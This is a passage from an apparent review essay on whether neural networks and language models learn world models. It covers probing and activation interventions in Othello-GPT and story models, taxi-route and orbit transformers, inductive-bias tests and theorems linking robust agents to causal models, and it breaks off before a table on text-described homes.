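Not every model compresses in this way. After its early training, a version of OLMo2 with 1 billion parameters slowly drifted away from the line, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family also failed to approach it. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model must reach a certain size to compress so much text well. They also cite older work on simple networks that casts doubt on the general theory. In some of those networks, compression depended on the mathematical function each artificial neuron applied, and others generalised well without compressing.

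Still, across 47 open models, the ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks, while the amount of information about the following text had almost no correlation with performance. This suggests that leaving out irrelevant detail matters, although better training data could improve both the ratio and the scores. The ratio did not predict how well models follow precise instructions.

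The choice of target is the main limitation for world features. A model could reach the limit exactly and still omit every feature that doesn't affect the next few tokens, such as the colour of Anna's box. The measurements show the total amount of information but not which features it concerns. Conklin and colleagues found that most of the information in the models' activations concerned the current token and the three before it, which leaves a smaller share for anything established earlier in a text.

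Developers also change the training target after the first stage. In the essay *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin argues that once a model is trained to give answers people prefer, the information worth keeping becomes whatever helps it produce those answers. The evidence is mixed. In the Llama family, this later training consistently increased the information about which of two answers people prefer. It did the same in Gemma 3 models, but earlier Gemma models showed no clear pattern.

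### Compression into categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether language models group things as people do. They used psychological studies from the 1970s in which people judged how well 1,049 items fit 34 categories. People consider both robins and penguins birds, for example, but see robins as more typical. The researchers took representations of these items from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters and grouped them with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby vectors together.

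The groups matched human categories fairly well. On a score where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, and static word embeddings did about as well as many newer models. Word statistics therefore seem enough for much of this broad sorting, as they were for countries and centuries.

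The models did worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close the vector for each item, such as "robin", was to the vector for its category's name, "bird", and compared this with people's ratings of how typical the item was. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models. They conclude that language models preserve broad categories but lose finer distinctions.

This conclusion depends heavily on how typicality was measured. The main results use the vectors that enter a model's first layer, before the model has processed any context. The correlations were generally even weaker at the layers that best separated the categories, but a single distance to a category name may miss information that the activations contain in another form. For instance, ranking animals by speed using Llama-3-70B's activations produced much the same order as people's rankings. The absence of finer distinctions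 from one kind of similarity doesn't establish that the models have lost them.

Shani and colleagues also claim that models compress more efficiently than people. They had no outside target such as the following text, so they scored each grouping by

I(items; groups) + β × (average squared distance from each item to the centre of its group)

A lower score is better. The first term is the number of bits that a group's label gives about which item someone means, and the second is the distortion. They set β to 1 and measured distances between each model's own representations. The k-means groups scored better than the human categories for every number of groups tested.

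A small example shows why this comparison is unfair to people. Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with sparrow at 0, robin at 1, penguin at 5 and trout at 6. People put the three birds together and the trout by itself, while k-means puts the penguin with the trout:

| Grouping | Bits | Distortion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, robin, penguin / trout | 0.81 | 3.5 | 4.31 |
| Sparrow, robin / penguin, trout | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

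The second grouping scores much better, although it misclassifies the penguin. It has to do well on distortion because k-means is designed to minimise it, in the same space where the score measures it. People's categories could score as well only if people arranged animals just as the model does.

The score also failed to predict how well models did on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Shani and colleagues take this as a sign that people's apparent inefficiency serves a purpose, such as flexible reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the score doesn't measure anything that matters for such tasks. Conklin and colleagues' ratio, which measures compression against text the model has to predict, did correlate with performance.

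Zaslavsky and colleagues found that human colour names are close to optimal by measuring what a listener can learn about a colour from its name. Shani and colleagues instead measured how well human categories summarise distances between representations inside a language model, a purpose for which people did not develop words like "bird".

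## Whether models use the features that can be decoded

Most of the evidence so far comes from reading a model's activations without changing them. To find out whether a model uses what a probe can read, researchers have to alter the activations, as in the earlier example of Rome and Oslo.

### How a decodable feature can be idle

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a simple way for a feature to be decodable but unused. One part of the activations contains the feature, while the later layers compute the output from another part.

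Suppose a model represents each city by two numbers, one for its latitude and one for how cold its climate is. Cairo is (−1, −1), Rome is (0, 0) and Oslo is (1, 1). The model's score for "snow" as the next word is twice the second number. A probe can read latitude perfectly from the first number, but changing that number has no effect on the score.

In real models, a linear probe can combine all the thousands of numbers in each token's activations, so some combination may well match a simple feature that the later layers never use. A model can also use a feature for one question but not for another.

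### How to alter a feature

After altering the activations, a researcher lets the remaining layers finish the computation and compares the output with what would be correct in the altered world. The output has to match, since almost any large disturbance will change it in some way.

Even then, the change may affect the output by altering another feature. In the example above, latitude and cold rise together, so a probe with a penalty on large weights will give each number a weight of about one half. The smallest change that raises Rome's decoded latitude from 0 to 1 then adds 1 to both numbers, and the score for "snow" rises from 0 to 2. The researcher would conclude that the model uses latitude, when it uses only climate. Adding northern cities with mild climates to the probe's training data would help the probe distinguish latitude from cold.

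Researchers can also remove a feature and see whether the model gets worse. The crudest method, ablation, switches off some of the network's neurons. Millière and Buckner point out that a single neuron often helps represent several features, so ablating it to remove one can disrupt the others. Iterative nullspace projection is more selective. Researchers train a linear probe, delete the part of the activations that it uses, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat. If the model then does worse at a task, the deleted information probably mattered. Researchers should also test the effect of deleting equally large parts in random directions, because any deletion of that size might have done the same harm.

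Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations on one input with its activations on another. A researcher saves a model's activations on "The capital of France is", then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is", replacing one component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", that component carries information about the country, and the model uses that information.

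All these methods can produce activations that never occur naturally. If a researcher edits the activations for Rome to encode a latitude of 70 degrees north, the rest of the activations may still indicate Italy and a warm climate, and the output may change because of this mismatch rather than the new latitude. An unchanged output also doesn't prove that the feature was unused, because the model may hold several copies of it or restore it in a later layer.

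### The board in an Othello model

The best-known interventions on a world model come from a network trained on a board game, not on language. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The model received only moves such as "C4", and was not given the rules, the board or which squares are neighbours.

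After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time on games it had never seen. A version trained on a much smaller collection of human championship games made illegal predictions 5.17 per cent of the time.

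The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares, while probes with one hidden layer were wrong about only 1.7 per cent at the model's best layer. Probes of the second kind were wrong about at least 25 per cent of squares when trained on a network with random parameters, so the trained model, rather than the probe, must do most of the computation needed to work out the board.

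To test whether the model used its representation of the board, they chose a position and a square, then altered the activations at the last move until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from white to black. A later layer could restore the square's original state from activations they hadn't changed, so they repeated the alteration at each remaining layer.

If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the model's N most likely moves and counted the illegal ones, plus the legal ones that were missing. The original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the altered board, and the predictions after the intervention averaged 0.12. Each wrong move counts twice because it also displaces a legal one, so an average of 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

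The result was even better on 1,000 boards that legal play can't produce, where the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model could not have memorised the legal moves for these boards from its training games. The test also reduces the worry about unnatural activations, since the model's predictions stayed accurate for boards very different from any in its training.

The original study concluded that the representation of the board was not linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) corrected this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, finding that the model represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Suppose a number in the activations is +1 for the player's own disc and −1 for the opponent's. On Black's turn, +1 means black, but on White's turn it means white. A linear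 probe for black would find no consistent pattern, while one for "mine" would work perfectly. Nanda and colleagues could then control the model's moves by adding and subtracting vectors. The original linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong feature, so a failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing.

A model can represent the board without applying the rules of Othello in a general form. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who worked on the original study, acknowledge that later investigations found brittle heuristics in the model's predictions. Nanda and colleagues also saw hints of several mechanisms for finding legal moves near the end of a game. For example, a model might have one local rule for a row near the top edge and another for the same pattern near the bottom, or it might treat most empty squares as legal late in the game. Many of these rules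 would take parts of the board as input, so altering the model's representation of the board would still change its moves. The interventions therefore show that the model uses this representation, but they don't show how general its rules are.

The moves a model was trained to predict also affect which parts of the board it uses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues altered one square at a time and measured the effect on each model's top prediction. In the model trained on random games, almost no squares mattered except those that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because expert moves depend on the whole position.

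### Beakers in a story

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) ran an earlier test on BART and T5. These language models had learned from ordinary text, and they process a whole text before generating a continuation. In one task, a text lists the contents of several beakers and gives instructions for draining, pouring and mixing them, but never states the final contents. A second task comes from a text adventure game in which a player opens containers and moves objects.

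The models had additional training on these texts. Linear probes then decoded the final state of each beaker from the activations at the words that first described it. These activations can reflect later events because the models processed the whole text first.

| | Beakers fully correct | All beakers in a text correct | Game objects fully correct | Whole game states correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
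| BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Network with random parameters | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing changes | 62.7% | 0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

The probes did better than the baselines, but only by about 10 points on single beakers. Many beakers keep their original contents, so guessing that nothing changed is often correct. T5 without the additional training still scored 74.1 per cent on beakers, which suggests that most of the ability came from its general training on text.

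The intervention used two texts with the same opening, one that empties the first beaker and one that empties the second. In the activations for the first text, the researchers replaced the ones at the words describing the second beaker with the corresponding activations from the second text. No text had produced this combination, but it should represent both beakers as empty. The researchers then checked whether the model's next instruction avoided taking liquid from either beaker.

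After the swap, 57.7 per cent of BART's instructions and 75.4 per cent of T5's were consistent with both beakers being empty. Without it, the figures were 16 to 20 per cent for BART and 29 to 38 per cent for T5. Even in ordinary texts, the models' instructions were consistent with a single beaker being empty only 87 to 96 per cent of the time. If errors about the two beakers were independent and occurred at those rates, about 84 per cent of BART's instructions and 81 per cent of T5's would be consistent with both being empty. By that standard, the swap worked nearly as well as possible in T5 and clearly less well in BART.

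This is good evidence that the activations for a beaker affect what the models write about it, but weaker evidence that emptiness is the feature responsible, because the swap replaced everything the model had computed at those words. The activations could reflect that an instruction had just drained the beaker, and a model could avoid recently drained beakers without representing how much was left. Swapping in the activations for a beaker that an instruction had only partly drained would help distinguish these explanations.

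### Maps learned from a prompt

Newer language models can learn small maps from a prompt without additional training, but don't always use them. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues studied this in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026). In one version of the task, they placed 16 fruits on a 4-by-4 grid and walked at random between neighbouring fruits. The model received a list of the fruits visited, 48 to 80 entries long, followed by six pairs in which the second fruit was two steps to the right of the first. It then had to complete another pair.

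The example pairs are necessary because the walk doesn't determine which direction is right. As with the towns of Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dell, a mirrored map would fit the same list.

An earlier study by Lepori and colleagues found that models fail at this task even when their activations reflect the grid. Matsutani and colleagues found the grid with a linear probe trained to give neighbouring fruits nearby positions. In a middle layer of Qwen3-4B-Base, the probe could tell a pair of neighbours from a pair of non-neighbours about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

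They then added up to 32 demonstrations before the question, each with a new arrangement of fruits, a walk, some example pairs and a correct answer. All nine models they tested became more accurate, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80 per cent. The probe scores hardly changed, so the gain in accuracy doesn't seem to have come from a better map.

Much of the improvement came from a shortcut, the process of elimination. On the 4-by-4 grid, each fruit appears in only one of the eight possible pairs. The six example pairs and the fruit in the question therefore rule out 13 of the 16 fruits, and a model that guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time. When the researchers shuffled the walk in the question, which destroys the map, the Qwen3 models did nearly as well as they had without shuffling. The commercial models did clearly worse, so elimination can't fully explain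 their improvement.

To test whether the models used the map, Matsutani and colleagues repeatedly removed the parts of three Qwen3 models' activations from which a probe could read it. For comparison, they removed equally large parts in random directions. The table shows the average fall in the log probability of the correct answer across five kinds of grid. A fall of 0.13 cuts the probability by about 12 per cent.

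| Model | Map removed, no demonstrations | Random removal, no demonstrations | Map removed, 16 demonstrations | Random removal, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Removing the map did less harm than random removal when the models had no demonstrations, but slightly more when they had 16. The difference between the two kinds of removal changed by a statistically significant amount in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and grid. The researchers conclude that demonstrations make the models rely more on the map.

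However, the difference changed mainly because random removal became less harmful. Removing the map became more harmful on average only in the largest of the three models. The random removals are a reasonable correction if demonstrations make a model less sensitive to disturbances in general, but the evidence for greater use of the map is still indirect. The comparison also doesn't rule out effects through other features that matter for the task. And the removal was incomplete, since a new probe could still identify neighbours about 70 per cent of the time in the middle layer of Qwen3-4B-Base.

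Matsutani and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may help by moving the map to directions in the activations that the later layers can read better. Because the map moves, a probe trained without demonstrations reads it less well once they are present. In the example of Cairo, Rome and Oslo, this would be like moving latitude from the first number, which the model does not use, to the second. The experiments show that the map moves as the models improve, but not that the move causes the improvement.

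### What should count as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg combine several of these tests in their 2025 proposal. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into commands for its motors. The possible world model is the robot's position on a floor plan of the room. They ask whether it is:

- Readable: a simple function, such as a linear probe, can read the position from the activations.
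- Learned: no equally simple function can read it from the camera images.
- Emergent: no equally simple function can read it from the motor commands. Otherwise, the task itself would almost force the network to compute it.
- Causal: the position predicts some aspect of the output, even when a researcher alters it.

A world model can affect a network's output without fully determining it. A 2017 network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews had a neuron that tracked whether the review was positive. Fixing this neuron at one value made the network write positive text, and fixing it at another made it write negative text, although sentiment alone couldn't determine each character.

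The proposal covers only the current state of the world, so a network could qualify without representing what would happen if the robot moved. Good performance isn't enough to show that a system has a model either. A lookup table could predict every position in noughts and crosses, but calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful.

None of the cases below seems to fail the test for emergence. A list of legal Othello moves, for example, doesn't reveal the owner of every disc. The other criteria separate them more clearly:

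| Case | Readable | Learned | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board | Yes | Yes, since probes do badly on an untrained network | Yes, with few errors |
| Beakers in BART and T5 | Partly | Partly, since an untrained network does almost as well on single beakers | Yes, though less reliably in BART |
| Grid of fruits | Partly | Not established | Weak evidence, mainly with demonstrations |
| Llama-2's map of places | Yes, but coarsely | Disputed, since static embeddings contain much of it | Little tested |

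For the grid of fruits, the main doubt is that the map may only record the prompt. Fruits are neighbours on the grid exactly when they appear next to each other in the list, so counting adjacent words might reveal much of the grid. Matsutani and colleagues compared their probe with one trained on random numbers, which doesn't test this possibility. For the map of places, Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments on single neurons cover only small parts of the representation. Altering cities' decoded positions, as in the example of Rome and Oslo, would be a better test.

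The criteria also leave open how accurate a world model has to be. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow approximate matches and accept that a network may combine a world model with unrelated heuristics. This is sensible, since few networks do anything perfectly, but a network can therefore qualify even if the world model explains only a small part of its behaviour. They also allow a world model to be local, or to apply only to some inputs, and they suspect this is the most one can expect from a general-purpose system. The beakers are an example, because nobody has shown that the same representation works in texts about other things.

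Mainstream philosophical theories hold that a system represents a feature only if it can also misrepresent it, as Millière and Buckner explain. The proposal omits this requirement. A researcher could look for misrepresentation in a model's ordinary mistakes. If T5 wrote an instruction to pour from an empty beaker, the probe might show that its activations represented the beaker as full. The mistake would then come from an incorrect representation of the beakers rather than from failing to use a correct one. Li, Nye and Andreas left open whether the models' mistakes arise this way.

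## Whether the representations support generalisation to new tasks

T5's activations for an empty beaker affect what the model writes next in a story about beakers. That doesn't show whether the same activations would help it answer a different question, such as which beaker holds the most liquid.

Suppose a network learns to give driving directions in a city from records of past journeys. It can then meet three kinds of novelty:

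- a new item of a familiar kind, such as a journey between two addresses that no record connects
- a new condition, such as a closed road that forces the driver off the usual route
- a new task on the same streets, such as saying which of two hospitals is closer

A network trained on street journeys may handle a new journey by joining pieces of old ones. This works less well when a road is closed or the question is about distance, whereas a street map would help in all three cases. Only new conditions and new tasks therefore test whether the network kept the structure of the streets. Researchers mostly test probes on new items, such as place names the probes have not seen. Probes did worse on whole continents left out of their training data, but the language models had still read about those continents during their own training.

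### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions instead of natural language. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and wrote each ride as a list of turns on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each transformer learned to predict the next turn. Some were trained on shortest routes, some on routes varied to imitate traffic, and some on random walks.

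The networks did very well on the usual tests. Nearly all their predicted turns were possible, they usually found the shortest route between two intersections, and their activations seemed to encode the taxi's current location. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' routes looked little like Manhattan. It contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The networks' route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

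A network may predict almost every next turn correctly and still have almost no map, although perfect prediction would require the right map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, regardless of what is on the board, makes a legal move on more than 99 per cent of possible boards, because few of them have a full column.

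They therefore compare longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network with a map should accept the same continuations after both. If the routes lead to different intersections, it should accept some continuations after one that it rejects after the other.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, repeated the experiment with shortest routes. They also trained networks to predict several turns ahead, because this might force the networks to keep more of the map. The table compares ordinary training with their best method, which predicts eight turns ahead. A perfect map would score 100 throughout.

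| Test | Next turn only | Eight turns ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Complete routes that are valid | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Current intersection read correctly by a linear probe | 92.6% | 96.7% |
| Continuations of one route accepted after another route to the same place | 10.8% | 14.3% |
| Distinctions between different situations that match the map | 35.7% | 28.5% |
| Routes still valid with random detours | 69.2% | 73.3% |

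To create detours, Zhong and colleagues replaced the network's preferred turn with another legal one only 1 per cent of the time. A route of 50 turns would have about a 60 per cent chance of containing no detour, so detours harm performance more than the fall from 99.3 to 69.2 per cent suggests.

The taxi's location is a clear case of a feature that is decodable but not sufficient. A linear probe could nearly always identify the taxi's intersection, but the network's predictions still depended heavily on the route the taxi had taken there.

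Predicting further ahead helped only slightly, and it can introduce errors. In a small example, the training data contained the routes A → C → E and B → D → E. A model trained to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the connection from A to D, which no training route used, because C and D both lead to E. The best method in the table reduces this problem by matching each long-range prediction to the activations the network computes later on the true route.

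### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), three of whom had worked on the taxi study, developed a test of how models generalise to new tasks. When a few examples fit several rules, a learner's inductive bias determines which rule it tends to adopt. The researchers reason that a network that has learned the states of a world should generalise according to those states.

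For a world with a finite number of states, they give each state a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled inputs and record its predictions for other inputs. They then repeat this with 99 more random labellings and calculate two scores:

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Here x and x′ are two inputs, φ(x) is the true state after input x, and m(x) is the fine-tuned network's prediction. The probabilities are averages over pairs of inputs and over the random labellings. R-IB measures whether the network treats inputs with the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes inputs with different states.

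Suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line, R moves it one step right and L moves it one step left. The inputs R and RRL both end at position 2, while RR and RRRL both end at position 3. The table shows the predictions of two learners after fine-tuning on each of the four possible labellings, in the order R, RRL, RR, RRRL:

| Labels for positions 2 and 3 | Learner that goes by position | Learner that goes by the last move |
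|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The learner that uses position always gives R and RRL the same prediction, and does the same for RR and RRRL, so its R-IB is 1. Random labels often coincide, so inputs at different positions get the same prediction half the time and its D-IB is 0.5. This is the best possible result here. The learner that uses the last move has an R-IB of only 0.5. Its D-IB is 0.25 because it always gives the same prediction for R and RR, and for RRL and RRRL, although the inputs in each pair end at different positions. A learner that always predicted 0 would have an R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0, so the test needs both scores.

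The published scores are rescaled so that an uninformative model gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. On a line with five positions, a transformer trained to predict moves always ranked a legal move first, but scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Scores were lower on lines with more positions.

### Othello boards with the same legal moves

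The results for Othello were worse than the networks' play would suggest. The transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9 per cent of the time, but it scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with random parameters, fine-tuned on the same small datasets, scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this test, learning to predict Othello moves did not improve the first ability and weakened the second.

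Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks generalise according to which moves are legal next, and so treat different boards as the same if they allow the same moves. To test this, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, where the transformer scored 0.46, and pairs with different legal moves, where it scored 0.63. All five types of network scored lower when the legal moves were the same. Networks fine-tuned to reproduce the whole board often got discs wrong, but the legal moves on the mistaken board often matched those on the true one.

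This is compatible with the finding that altering the decoded board changes an Othello network's moves correctly. A network can use the board to find legal moves and still generalise by legal moves when it learns a new task from only 100 examples. The Othello test is also narrow, because all its inputs came from reordering the moves in one ten-move opening. This stopped networks from succeeding just by recognising the same moves in a new order, but it left most of the game untested.

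Other results in the same study are more favourable to the networks. The transformer trained on Othello was right 96 per cent of the time when fine-tuned to predict which colour has more discs, compared with 75 per cent for one with random parameters. Training on moves had therefore given it information useful for a new question about the board, even though the inductive bias scores don't reflect this.

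The study also claims that networks with better inductive bias scores transfer better to such tasks. It combines the two scores as R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and reports correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between this combined score and accuracy on three tasks, but gives only their sizes, not their signs. When recalculated from the published scores, the correlations are almost exactly the same size but negative, so networks with higher combined scores tended to do worse. One recurrent network with random parameters accounts for much of this negative correlation, since it distinguished boards almost perfectly but was among the worst on all three tasks. The probe is still a sensible test of how a network generalises from a few examples, but these data don't show that it predicts success on other tasks.

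### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

The best-known use of the inductive bias probe concerns planets. Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where it will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover. The question is whether a network that learns to predict orbits ends up with something like Newton's law or only something like Kepler's.

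Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, given as lists of coordinates. Its predictions for unseen systems had an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easier to reach here because planets move little between observations, but the transformer's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planets didn't move.

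They then fine-tuned the network on small datasets in which the answer depended only on the planets' positions, velocities and masses. It made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states. It also poorly predicted the force on each planet in our own solar system after they fine-tuned it on 1 per cent of the true forces.

A larger experiment used thousands of solar systems and applied symbolic regression to the network's force predictions. Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The search itself worked, because it found Newton's law in all five samples when applied to the predictions of a simple method that received the true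 masses, positions and velocities.

The program had to build a short formula from a few operations, such as sines, exponentials and multiplication, so it will produce a strange one when the network's predictions follow no simple law. The strange formulas therefore don't mean that the network calculates cosines of masses. They are better evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law than of what it had learned.

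The task is also flawed because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its orbit around a much heavier sun hardly does, so a network can't infer the mass from the orbit. The researchers partly avoided this problem by including two force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, which leaves only the effect of changing distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' movements. The force law derived from that network's predictions was F ∝ m₁ / exp(r), which is still wrong, so the missing mass information can't explain the whole failure.

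### Ellipses first, then forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came from how the original network was designed and trained. They first criticise its tokenisation. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, each starting with a random vector, so it had to learn from the orbits which positions were close together.

It learned this only roughly. A linear probe on the network's token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit turned into a blurred cloud. A network that can't recover distances accurately will struggle with a force that depends on distance. In smaller experiments with waves, the error in the spatial map followed

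1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × (training tokens)^(−1.15) × (vocabulary size)^1.33

By this formula, doubling the number of coordinate tokens requires about 2.2 times as much training data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues made three changes:

1. They gave the network coordinates as continuous numbers, so it no longer had to learn which positions are close together.
2. They added random noise to the earlier positions during training. Without this, small errors built up when the network predicted many steps ahead, and planets fell into the sun or flew away.
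3. They limited the network to the last two positions instead of up to 100.

With the first two changes, the network learned ellipses. A linear probe could read the dimensions and orientation of an orbit with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. After the third change, these results reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The network with the longer context, which had learned Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's force, predicted orbits more accurately over many steps, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise.

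The result for forces is weaker than an R² of 0.999 suggests. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that sees two positions and predicts the next one must come close to computing the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. The task therefore almost forces this feature on the network, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed the requirement of emergence to rule out such cases. All the orbits also had the same sun, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Finally, a linear probe shows only that the force can be decoded, whereas the original study tested whether a network would use it to generalise to a new task.

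The reply does show that the poor spatial map was not an unavoidable result of learning by prediction, because the same kind of network represents orbits well when it receives them in a suitable form. The description it learns depends on how much of the past its input includes.

Neither study shows how a language model behaves, because the orbit networks received only coordinates. Some of the same difficulties could affect language models, which also receive numbers as tokens and have long contexts. Continuous coordinates helped language models generalise to new parts of Los Angeles and London, which is consistent with the argument about tokenisation. But a language model's training text also states Newton's law and contains many worked examples, so the model doesn't have to discover the law from orbits. This doesn't establish whether it applies the law to unfamiliar data.

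### What a robust or general agent must have learned

The taxi and orbit networks each predict accurately on one task without a good model of the world, but two theorems show that success on a wide enough range of tasks requires one.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent whose reward depends on its decision and its surroundings. A researcher intervenes on the surroundings, for example by holding a switch in one position. The agent's regret is the difference between its average reward and the best average reward possible. They prove that if this regret stays low across a large enough set of interventions, a researcher can reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions. The model specifies which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities.

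A small example shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose an agent wins a point for correctly betting whether a lamp is on. It learns that somebody will force the lamp on with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. An optimal agent bets "off" when q is small and switches to "on" when the lamp's overall probability of being on passes one half. If the lamp is normally on with probability p and the agent switches at q = 0.375, then

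0.375 + 0.625 × p = 0.5

so p is 0.2. The researcher has learned from the bets alone how often the lamp is normally on. Repeating the test with a wall switch held up, and then held down, would show whether the switch affects the lamp.

For a perfect agent, the reconstructed model is exact. For one with a little regret, the error grows in proportion to the regret, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal relations. The converse also holds, since an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find decisions with low regret. The proofs depend on several conditions:

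- The agent's decision doesn't change the surroundings. This fits a forecaster but not a robot.
- The best decision depends on how the surroundings behave, since otherwise the agent would have no reason to learn about them.
- The agent does well under every mixture of a broad class of interventions, including ones on variables that it may not observe.
- The theorem covers almost all environments, but not finely balanced ones in which a variable affects the outcome without ever changing the average reward.

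*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. If an agent can reach a sufficiently varied set of simple goals with low regret, its choices contain an accurate model of what each action leads to. The model must become more accurate as the agent improves or can achieve more complex goals. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, and that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A 2026 follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that can't see the full state.

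These theorems are consistent with the failures in Manhattan and on the Othello board, because those networks didn't do well enough on varied tasks for the theorems to apply. The theorems also don't specify where a network stores its world model. A researcher could reconstruct that model from an agent's choices even if no linear probe could find it in the activations. For language models, the theorems imply that the important evidence is behaviour in new conditions and on new tasks, since a language model that did well on enough of them would have to contain the relevant structure.

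### Levers, forces and rooms described in text

In an early test of this kind, Wagner, Feder and Abend (2024, *Exploring the Learning Capabilities of Language Models using LEVERWORLDS*) gave language models lists of the masses, distances and sides of weights on a lever, and asked which way it would tip. They hid one distance, so the models had to learn both the law of the lever and how the hidden distance varies. They fine-tuned OPT models (Meta, 2022) with up to 6.7 billion parameters.

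The models learned the task but needed far more examples than simple statistical methods that already assumed something about its structure. Most of the difficulty was in learning the law of the lever, not in estimating the hidden distance. Models with random parameters did considerably worse, so training on text had helped. But these small, old models didn't generalise as if they already encoded the law, and a prompt explaining the setting made little difference.

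The orbit study included a small test of three stronger language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Each received the positions of a planet in each of five solar systems, with the force at 10 of the 450 time points, and had to predict the force at the other 440. Most of the predictions were poor, but the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. The test therefore measures whether the models recognised that Newton's law applied, and they might have done much better if the prompt had named the quantity.

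Pan, Liao and colleagues ran a larger test in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026). They described 100 simulated homes in eight languages and asked 13 language models about them. The easiest questions were about facts concerning single objects. Others were about how the room would look from a different viewpoint, or where things would be after a series of events. Changing the viewpoint gives the model a new task on the same room, while translating the description gives it a new condition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models and for people.

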